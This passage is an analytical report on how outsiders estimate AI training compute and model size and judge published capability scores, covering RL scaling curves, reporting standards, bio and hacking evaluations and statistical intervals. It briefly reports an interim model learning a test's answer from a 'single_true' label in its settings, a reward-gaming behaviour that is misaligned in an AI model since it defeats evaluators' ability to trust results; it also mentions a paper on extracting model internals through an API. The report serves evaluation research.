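Compute enters this formula only as the ratio C_mid / C, so a reader with a normalized axis could recover A and B but not the actual value of C_mid. A reader can also roughly convert GPU-hours to FLOP. The study used NVIDIA GB200 chips, which can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At that precision, the longest run used at most 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and probably far less, because chips rarely run near their peak speed.

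The steepness of these curves shows that Ord's rule barely applies outside OpenAI's charts. Under the formula, going from a fifth to four fifths of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. Khatri and colleagues measured a B of about 2 for their best method, so this step takes about four times as much compute. Ord's readings, fitted with the same formula between 0% and 100%, give a B of about 0.3, so the same step takes thousands of times as much.

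This doesn't mean that Meta's method was a thousand times better than OpenAI's, because Khatri and colleagues tested their models on problems much like the training problems and fitted each curve to a single run. Their best curve for the smaller model also leveled off at a score of about 61%, so extra compute alone would not have taken it to 80%. Changing the training method can move this ceiling. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better at small scale did worse at large scale. The starting model also matters, since a larger one overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. A straight line like OpenAI's cannot show where the ceiling is or whether a different method would raise it.

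In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such curves predict later training. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the scores, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the version trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line, while the version trained on math and code leveled off and fell further and further below it. Predictions were reliable for math tests but much less so for coding and planning.

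They also found that RL often raised the share of math problems a model solved in one attempt while lowering the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The o1 charts show only results from single attempts, so a reader can't tell whether RL enabled o1 to solve new problems or made it more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes.

### What developers have disclosed since

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times as much compute as before. A chart in the launch video suggested to Ord that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute. R&D World reported that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba credited the cluster with enabling ten times more RL compute than any rival model used. Outsiders can't check that comparison without the rivals' totals. "Pretraining scale" could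 also mean either the number of chips or the total number of operations.

If Ord read the chart correctly, xAI could no longer scale up RL much further without a large increase in total training compute. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by about 9%. When RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Epoch had expected RL to catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, if it kept growing tenfold every few months. Its growth would then have to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year. AI capabilities have continued to improve quickly since then, but without figures for RL compute, outsiders can't say how much of the improvement came from more RL.

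Open-weight developers have given figures in real units. DeepSeek used 100,000 H800 GPU-hours for the RL training of R1-Zero, a sister model of R1. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of R1-Zero's pretraining compute. NVIDIA reported 140,000 H100 GPU-hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Using the speed and efficiency that Epoch assumed for NVIDIA's chips, DeepSeek's hours come to about 10²³ FLOP. Epoch's estimate for R1 was about six times as high. Differences in the two models' training may explain part of the gap, but estimates of RL compute can be off by a large factor even for a fairly open developer.

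OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra gives no compute figure in its training section. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) charts scores against RL compute "measured in steps", and the scores rise in a straight line on a log axis. A step is one round of attempts followed by an update to the model. Its size differs between developers, so a thousand steps could mean very different amounts of compute. Khatri and colleagues normally used 768 attempts per step, while Cheng and colleagues used 8,192.

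Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate pretraining compute. The model uses 34.7 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before RL, which comes to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. Microsoft describes the RL stage as steady gains over many thousands of steps. During that stage it raised the response limit from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, so late responses could be 16 times as long as early ones. If responses grow during training, a chart with steps on its axis makes the later gains look as if they took less compute than they did.

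## Do reported test scores come with the baselines needed to judge them?

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its o1 charts but printed them on the score axes. Even with the numbers, readers need context to judge a score. Whether 60% on a biology test is alarming depends on what human experts score, how many questions there were and how many the model refused to answer. Developers can supply more of this context than they did in early 2025. OpenAI, for example, compared GPT-6 Astra with human experts on all four of its laboratory-skills tests, though it said less about the conditions under which the model and the experts worked. Outsiders can check very little when the test questions are secret.

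### What a reader needs beside a score

Suppose researchers test whether a model helps novices carry out a laboratory procedure. They give 20 people the model, and 12 succeed. That result doesn't show whether the model helped unless there is also a *control group*, a similar set of people who have only a search engine and textbooks. If 11 of 20 people in the control group succeed, the model made almost no difference. If only 3 do, the success rate was four times as high with the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests, distinguishes these "human uplift studies" from benchmarks, in which the model answers questions by itself. For a benchmark, the closest thing to a control group is the score of human experts on the same questions, or of software that anyone can already use.

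The smaller the trial, the more luck can affect its result. With 20 people in each group, 12 successes against 7 could be chance. More attempts also raise the chance of at least one success. A model that solves a problem on one try in five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of solving it at least once in five independent tries, so a developer could truthfully report either 20% or 67%. Results also depend on time and tools. A novice with two months and heavy use of the model may get further than one with an afternoon, and a model with web search may give better advice than the same model without it.

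Readers also need to know which version of the model the researchers tested. The public version may refuse dangerous questions, so a low score could reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. A *helpful-only* version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, shows what an attacker might get by defeating the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testing only the safeguarded version can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses the safeguards.

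### When is a lead large enough to count?

Suppose model A answers 41 of 50 questions correctly and model B answers 45. For a proportion p measured on n questions, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This comes to 69% to 90% for A and 79% to 96% for B. The two intervals overlap, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether B is better, so the difference needs its own interval:

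0.90 − 0.82 ± 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18/50 + 0.90 × 0.10/50) = 0.08 ± 0.135.

B could be anywhere from 5.5 points worse to 21.5 points better. With the same percentages, the test would need about 145 questions for that range to exclude zero.

That calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. If both models answered the same 50 questions, the developer could use a more sensitive test that compares them question by question. In the case most favorable to B, it answered correctly every question that A did, plus four more. If two equally good models differed on four questions, all four would favor the same model 12.5% of the time (2 × ½⁴). That is still above the usual cutoff of 5%, so the scores do not establish which model is better.

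### A thousandfold difference in cost

An error range accounts for chance, but not for differences in how a developer ran the models. In an analysis published by Forethought, Toby Ord examined one such case, the chart that accompanied OpenAI's announcement of o3. The chart shows results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but that earlier language models couldn't solve. The best result was 32% for o1 and 88% for o3, and many people concluded that o3 was far more capable.

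The horizontal axis shows the cost per task on a logarithmic scale. Compared with o1's low-compute run, o3's cheaper run used over ten times the inference compute, and its expensive run used over 1,000 times as much. The expensive run cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark, but not o1. Since the chart shows no o1 and o3 results at the same cost, a reader can't tell how much of the gain came from a better model, how much from spending more and how much from the tuning. Ord asked developers to test models over overlapping ranges of cost, and ideally to add curves for human performance and for plain repeated attempts.

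He also estimated that o3's result would take about five years to become affordable, because costs had been falling about fourfold a year and 4⁵ is roughly 1,000. That estimate has held up less well than his objection to the original chart, which still stands. The ARC-AGI leaderboard later began to publish charts of the kind he wanted, which made it possible to measure the progress. By June 2025, he put the fall in cost for the same performance at about fiftyfold since o1-preview, which was then nine months old. At fourfold a year, that fall would have taken nearly three years.

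### What studies of reporting have found

STREAM turns a checklist like this into a grading scheme. People from organizations including METR, the research group GovAI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio wrote it in consultation with 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat behind a test, the test's construction and grading, how the developer ran the model, the scores, the baseline and the interpretation. A model report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. A report gets credit only for what it contains, so if it omits the human scores, it loses those points even if the benchmark's original paper gives them. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a thorough account of a poor test could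 get full marks.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who co-wrote STREAM, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Two analysts graded most of the tests independently, the group settled disagreements, and the companies were invited to object. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. Seven criteria, including giving a sample question and stating what evidence would overturn the company's conclusions, went unmet in all three reports. These reports were among the most detailed at the time, so the rest of the industry probably did worse.

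Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see improvement but not how dangerous the model might be. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), where the experts had to pick every correct statement while Gemini had the easier task of picking a single answer.

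OpenAI used that easier format for o3, which scored 59%, the same as o1. SecureBio, which created the VCT, later ran both models in the harder format and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. Scores in the easier format had probably reached a ceiling, which hid real progress on a dangerous skill. OpenAI has since fixed this by testing GPT-6 Astra in SecureBio's preferred format, which gives credit only for the complete set of correct statements.

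Even when a report gives a human score, it may not describe the people tested. McCaslin and colleagues note that some reports place a model "above human average" without defining the people's level of expertise, citing a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues that recommends standards for human baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks that test models on images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a numerical score. Just one stated a time limit for its annotators. Without that information, human scores are hard to compare, because one group may have had a minute per question and another an hour.

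Academic checklists don't cover some of these gaps. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compared 22 concerns about evaluation with the author checklists used by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and the ACL community, which studies language processing. Both checklists cover statistical uncertainty and computing resources, but neither has a targeted item for 14 of the concerns. That count depends on how the researchers matched concerns to items, and authors may address a concern without being prompted.

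### GPT-6 Astra's biology and hacking tests

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra does better than the 2025 reports on some of these points. It describes four tests of laboratory skills, which the company uses to judge whether a model could help novices create known biological threats. Four other tests cover biological design, including one on predicting how mutations change the function of the human protein SHP2. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into working attacks. The table shows what the card's text reports about each test.

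| What a reader needs | Four laboratory tests | SHP2 protein test | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Human experts | Threshold informed by a survey of 14 experts | No human score |
| Number of items | 60 to 322 questions | 411 mutations, about half held out | 41 flaws |
| Attempts per item | Not stated | Not stated | Five |
| Inference budget | Estimated API cost for the virology test | Not stated | More than one effort level |
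| Tools | Not stated | Not stated | Source code, binaries, debugging tools |
| Version of the model | Astra, with refusals counted two ways | Astra and a helpful-only version | Astra |

Readers can estimate error ranges for the laboratory tests from the number of questions. The brackets in the next table give 95% Wilson intervals in percent, calculated assuming one attempt per question. They would be somewhat too wide if OpenAI averaged several attempts. It probably did so on ProtocolQA, unless the graders gave partial credit, because 41.36% of 108 questions is not a whole number. The TroubleshootingBench intervals may be too narrow, because its questions come in groups of three about the same protocol.

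| Test | Questions | Experts | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% (50–61) | 63.1% (58–68) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% (33–51) | 45.4% (36–55) |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Not stated | 80% | 63.3% (51–74) | 90.0% (80–95) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% (41–56) | 63.5% (56–71) |

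OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests. The treatment of refusals doesn't affect this conclusion for virology or TroubleshootingBench, but it determines the result for tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists rarely write down. Astra's unadjusted score of 63.3% on that test corresponds to 38 correct answers out of 60, and its adjusted score of 90% corresponds to 54, which implies 16 refusals or partial answers. Counting those as correct gives an upper bound, as OpenAI intended. Leaving them out gives 38 of 44, or 86%. Without the adjustment, a reader would conclude that Astra fell well short of the experts. But a reader who compared only adjusted scores across several system cards could overestimate Astra's improvement, because it refused more often than earlier models. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some reported scores to these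 more frequent refusals, not to greater ability.

SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra on the VCT and reported a score of 57.8%, excluding refusals. OpenAI's figures for the virology questions are 55.8% and 63.1%. All three are far above the threshold, so the choice of figure doesn't matter here. But a reader who compared SecureBio's figure for one model with OpenAI's for another could mistake a difference in how the scores were calculated for a difference in ability.

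The human baselines are less certain than their decimal places suggest. On three of the tests, OpenAI sets the threshold at its estimate of the 80th percentile of expert scores. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile falls between the third- and fourth-highest scores, so two people largely determine it. The card states that the 19 ProtocolQA experts had PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, but not how much time they had to answer or whether they could look things up. If they had to answer quickly from memory, the threshold is too low, and a model could pass it without matching a scientist working under normal conditions.

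No expert or team has taken the tests for the more serious "Critical" level, so they have no measured human baseline. One test involves predicting which variants of a viral shell will package successfully. A simple method based on an open-weight protein model scores 0.288 on it and Astra scores 0.528, which shows that Astra adds something to what people could already do. OpenAI set the threshold for this test at 0.600 with guidance from internal and external experts. For the other three, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts, and acknowledged that choosing a threshold was difficult. A score below the threshold is therefore below a level that experts judged to be worrying, but it could still be above what experts can do.

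Anthropic often uses its own earlier models as the comparison. In the executive summary of its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the two models match or exceed Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, and that Mythos 5.1 beats Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests in the card. These comparisons show which model is stronger, but readers need a human or practical reference point to know how much damage any of them could do.

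The checklist should also cover grading. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark that Anthropic had not used for the published scores, and the company later corrected the card. OpenAI found that the public grader for another hacking test, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably identify the cause of a flaw, and added an AI agent to check. An automated grader may also measure something other than what readers assume. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

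### Model 2's score on secret problems

Model 2, the unreleased model in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, scored 62.8% on CoBench, an internal test of whether a model can diagnose the root causes of problems that arose at the company. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Outsiders cannot try the problems because they come from the company's own past work.

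Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so the 62.8% is Model 2's success rate on only the remaining problems. If Anthropic started with 100 problems and removed 40, all of which Model 2 could solve, Model 2's success rate on the full set would be about 78%. The filter also puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage by removing the problems it was most likely to solve, which may explain some of Model 2's eight-point lead over it. Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is better evidence, although the filter may have affected Mythos 5 as well if the same problems are easy for both Mythos models.

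The reliability of the ranking depends on the number of problems. By the method used above for models A and B, it would take about 120 problems for the lead over Mythos 5 to be statistically clear, and about 290 for the lead over Mythos Preview. Comparing the models problem by problem could require fewer. The human comparison is also incomplete. Anthropic's staff solved every problem in the set, so they would collectively score 100%, but this doesn't show how many a single researcher could diagnose in an hour or a week. Testing individual researchers would show whether 85% is a sensible threshold.

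Model 2 probably diagnoses Anthropic's hardest past problems better than Mythos 5 does, but it is still well short of the company's threshold for replacing its staff. The score is weak evidence of how Model 2 would do on new problems, elsewhere, or in deciding what to work on. Other tests don't settle the matter either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Model 2's small lead on Anthropic's capability index has wide error bars, and that the model has not been through the full set of tests the company runs before deployment. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also gave weight to internal tests, and it relied substantially on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

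### Contamination and hazardous details

Developers have good reason to keep some test questions secret, because publishing them can contaminate the training data of later models. OpenAI saw a sign of contamination on ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100%. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but took control of the program using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore warned that the score may be inflated.

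It also built a private version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, which it says was after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra's training data runs to August 6, so it could still include some of the flaws. But during this test Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have recalled from published reports.

Outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model was supposed to work out which of five candidates would bind to a target without knowing how many did. Some interim versions of Astra learned the number from a label in the test's settings that contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI caught this by reading the transcripts and has retired the test, partly for that reason. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one sample question, which would show readers what a test involves while keeping the rest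 private. Their example is Anthropic's 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", whose description doesn't make clear whether the model has to recall facts or plan.

The second objection is that details of a dangerous test could serve as instructions. A realistic question about modifying a pathogen may contain useful information, and a good answer certainly would. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and show how a developer could black out the pathogen, the genes and the laboratory steps while leaving enough to convey how hard the question is. If that would still reveal too much, a developer can earn the points by giving the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing that body's confirmation. Anthropic did something similar for its 2025 pilot risk report. It showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

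Both objections concern the content of questions and answers. They are a poor reason to withhold the number of attempts, the error range or the time human experts had, none of which would help a model memorize a test or a person build a weapon. It is harder to decide whether to publish a detailed account of the prompts and tools that produced a model's best performance, since it could help an attacker get the same performance.

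## How closely can outsiders estimate withheld compute and model size?

If the developer of an open-weight model publishes the number of training tokens, outsiders can usually estimate the training compute to within a factor of 3. For the leading closed models, they have to guess more of the inputs, so a factor of 10 is more realistic. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of AI models, grades estimates by their expected error. Nine times in ten, a "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31.

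### Counting operations

The most accurate way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six operations. Epoch AI prefers this method to counting chips because it doesn't require an assumption about how efficiently the chips ran. For Llama 3.1 405B, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reported.

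The parameter count in the rule should include only the parameters the model uses for each token. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times as high. The rule also leaves out attention, which matters more when a model writes long answers, as it does in RL. In V3, attention takes about as much compute as the rest of the calculation once the preceding text reaches 5,000 tokens, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*.

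The method is much less reliable when one input is a guess. The Chinese company Zhipu said its GLM-4 models were trained on ten trillion tokens but did not give their size. Epoch AI combined the token count with a speculative parameter count of 200 billion to get 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and graded the result "likely". For GPT-6 Astra, readers have only a lower bound on the token count and no parameter count.

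### Counting chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

*Utilization* is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. An NVIDIA H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 100,000 of them at full speed would perform 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% utilization typical for large runs, but calculated only about 23% for DeepSeek V3. With a cautious range of 15% to 35%, the run comes to between 1.2 and 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For scale, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

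The range widens quickly if the developer withholds the duration or the number of chips:

| Chips | Days | Utilization | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90 | 15–35% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 30–180 | 15–35% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ to 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 14 |
| 50,000–200,000 | 30–180 | 15–35% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 56 |

The last row overstates the uncertainty because it assumes all three guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each range covers 90% of the likely values, the combined range is about 4 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶, or a factor of 3.4 either side of the middle. That is still too wide to show whether a model passed the legal threshold of 10²⁶.

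A 180-day training run would not be unusual. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It put the sensible maximum at about nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better chips and methods. The type of chip and the number format also affect the estimate. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and the newer GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit.

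Sometimes a developer discloses enough to estimate a model's training compute by both methods. For Llama 3 70B, Epoch AI estimated 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by counting operations, and 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP from Meta's 6.4 million GPU-hours and an assumed utilization of 43%. If the first estimate is right, utilization was about 28%. For the older Llama 2 70B, the two estimates differ by less than 10%.

GPT-4's training compute is much harder to estimate, since Epoch had to rely on secondhand reports of the hardware and the training time. Epoch estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% range from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, but that range is only as reliable as the reports. Epoch's methods page gives a wider margin of error, using GPT-4 as the example of a "speculative" estimate, which could be off by a factor of 31.

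### Working back from benchmark scores

When someone knows a model's compute, they can predict roughly how well it could score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 7,000 models, most of them variants that people had made by further training a shared base model. For each of six benchmarks they fitted an S-curve that about 98% of the models fall below:

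score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀C)),

where C is the base model's pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest value of the curve and y₀ + L is its ceiling. With 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could expect to reach up to 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues then checked curves from earlier models against later ones. On four benchmarks the share of models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. On MATH, later models kept beating it.

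Outsiders looking at a closed model have the score and want the compute, so they need to solve for C:

log₁₀C = [ln((score − y₀) / (y₀ + L − score)) − a] / b.

The curve marks the best scores developers achieve with a given amount of compute, so the result is closer to a minimum than an estimate. A model that scores 54% on MATH probably used at least 10²⁴ FLOP, but a poorly trained one might have used ten times as much. Near the ceiling, y₀ + L − score approaches zero, so a small change in the score causes a very large change in the estimate. On MATH, even the minimum is too high if a newer model gets the same score with less compute.

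Epoch AI found that accuracy on the GPQA Diamond benchmark rises by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of the scores in its data have a standard error of about 3 points, or a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. Chance alone can therefore make a compute estimate based on one of these scores too high or too low by a factor of about three.

Differences in training efficiency between models cause larger errors. GPT-4 scored 33% in Epoch's data, and Llama 3.1 70B, released about a year later, scored 45%. The 12-point rule implies that GPT-4 used a tenth of Llama's compute, but Epoch's direct estimates show it used about 2.7 times as much, so the rule is off by a factor of about 27. Epoch reduces such errors by combining many benchmarks and comparing only models with similarly efficient training. RL makes compute even harder to estimate because it can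 raise scores a great deal with little extra compute.

### Estimating size from what a model remembers

A model needs parameters to store obscure facts, such as the founding year of a little-known museum, because it can't work them out however efficiently it reasons. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this to estimate the size of closed models. Li asked 93 open-weight models 1,400 factual questions, from very easy to extremely obscure, and found that each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points to the score. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of 2 and 86% within a factor of 3. The method gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

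These ranges may be too narrow for the largest models, because only two of the open models have more than about a trillion parameters. Refusals also lower the estimates. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 892 billion parameters, while the estimate for the later Opus 4.8 is 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds.

The choice of questions and scoring rules matters even more. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that many of the hardest questions were ambiguous and some of the official answers were wrong, and its corrections lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li has since removed ambiguous questions and stopped deducting points for wrong answers, which led to the current estimate of 4.7 trillion. All three estimates come from the same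 basic method, yet the highest is more than six times the lowest.

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) estimates only a lower bound on a model's size. He tests how well the model predicts the next word in texts that almost every developer's training data includes, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. He calibrated the method on 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token, then tried it on 16 that use only some. None of his lower bounds exceeded the true size.

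Both methods estimate a model's total parameters, but the rule for compute uses the number active per token. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, about 260 billion would be active per token at DeepSeek V3's ratio of active to total parameters, or about 720 billion at the ratio of Google's Gemma 4 26B. Even with a good estimate of total size and a public token count, the compute could be uncertain by a factor of almost three.

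In one case, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's public interface to recover the exact *hidden dimension* of three models, as described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The hidden dimension is how many numbers represent each token inside a model. It was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and the third model was gpt-3.5-turbo. The hidden dimension doesn't determine the parameter count, which also depends on the number of layers and their design. The paper also discusses possible defenses, so outsiders can't rely on this method working on current models.

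### Price, speed and delay

Larger models cost more to run, so analysts also look at a model's price and response speed. Price is a poor guide because it includes an unknown profit margin. In January 2025 OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, and DeepSeek charged $2.20 for R1, which performed about as well. Epoch AI thought most of this difference came from OpenAI's margin. Anyone who assumed that price was proportional to size would have estimated that o1 was about 27 times as large as R1.

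Delay can reveal something about a model's design. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured how long four models took to start answering prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. If every token attends to all earlier ones, the work grows with the square of the prompt's length, so Epoch fitted the curve

delay = α + βx + γx²,

where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. A γ well above zero suggests that this full attention takes up much of the time.

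| Model | γ | 95% range | Extra delay per 10,000 tokens at 100,000 | Same at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 | 0.07 s | 0.22 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 | 0.14 s | 0.32 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

Epoch concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic had made very different design choices. The evidence is strong for Sonnet, but Opus's delays varied so much that its range includes Terra's value. The companies' prices are consistent with this conclusion. OpenAI charges double for input when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's rate stays the same.

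The measurements don't reveal a model's size, because a developer can shorten the delay by using more chips. Sonnet takes about 13 seconds to read a million tokens. Reading takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so at 50% utilization that time would fit a model with 26 billion active parameters on eight H100s or one with 205 billion on 64 equally well.

### Power, spending and data centers

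A developer can hide the size of a training run more easily than a data center. Power use, construction and cloud bills leave evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses this evidence to estimate the computing capacity, in H100 equivalents, that five AI developers used in December 2025. The last column is based on Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an earlier and more tentative analysis.

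| Developer | H100 equivalents (median) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own figures for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's total, with a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo, cloud bills, an Amazon site |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's total, with a guess at the lab's share |
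| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Two large data centers in Memphis |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its power capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into an estimate of computing power, using the power needs of NVIDIA's chips and an assumed mix of chip generations. An estimate based on media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 gave a broadly similar total. That agreement makes the estimate for OpenAI more credible than the one for Anthropic, which draws partly on a competitor's guess.

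These estimates are much more precise than those for single models, but they only set a ceiling on a training run. If Anthropic had devoted all its December 2025 capacity to one training run for 90 days at 35% utilization, the run would have used about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. But developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its products. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending on research compute when they prepared to sell shares to the public, and Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a minority of that spending.

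A reported budget for a specific model is more useful. Mistral reportedly spent less than €20 million training Mistral Large. Epoch AI estimated about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by assuming the full €20 million, a price of €1.90 per H100-hour and 30% utilization. The true figure would be higher if Mistral paid less per hour, and lower if it spent well under €20 million.

### Five guesses about Claude Mythos

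Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without disclosing its compute or size. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt (2026) first guessed 10²⁷ FLOP based on Anthropic's overall computing supply, then halved the figure after considering the hardware. A reader who replied to the post estimated more than twice the revised figure. The table adds two guesses at the model's size.

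| Estimate | Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, first guess | 10²⁷ FLOP | Anthropic's overall computing supply |
| Greenblatt, revised | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | A third of about 500,000 Amazon Trainium2 chips, three months, 30% utilization |
| Reply to Greenblatt | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 300 megawatts of chips, three months, 40% utilization |
| *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) | 10 trillion parameters or more | What the newest generation of chips can train and serve |
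| Li, for Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion parameters (1.1 to 11.2 trillion) | Factual recall, and a size similar to that of Mythos |

The reply also estimates model size, assuming that compute is best used with 120 training tokens per active parameter. Total compute is then 6 × N × 120N = 720N², where N is the number of active parameters. With 10²⁷ FLOP, this gives 1.2 trillion active parameters and about 140 trillion tokens, and the reply suggests at least 5 to 10 trillion parameters in total. Because N grows with the square root of compute, a tenfold error in compute would change N only about threefold.

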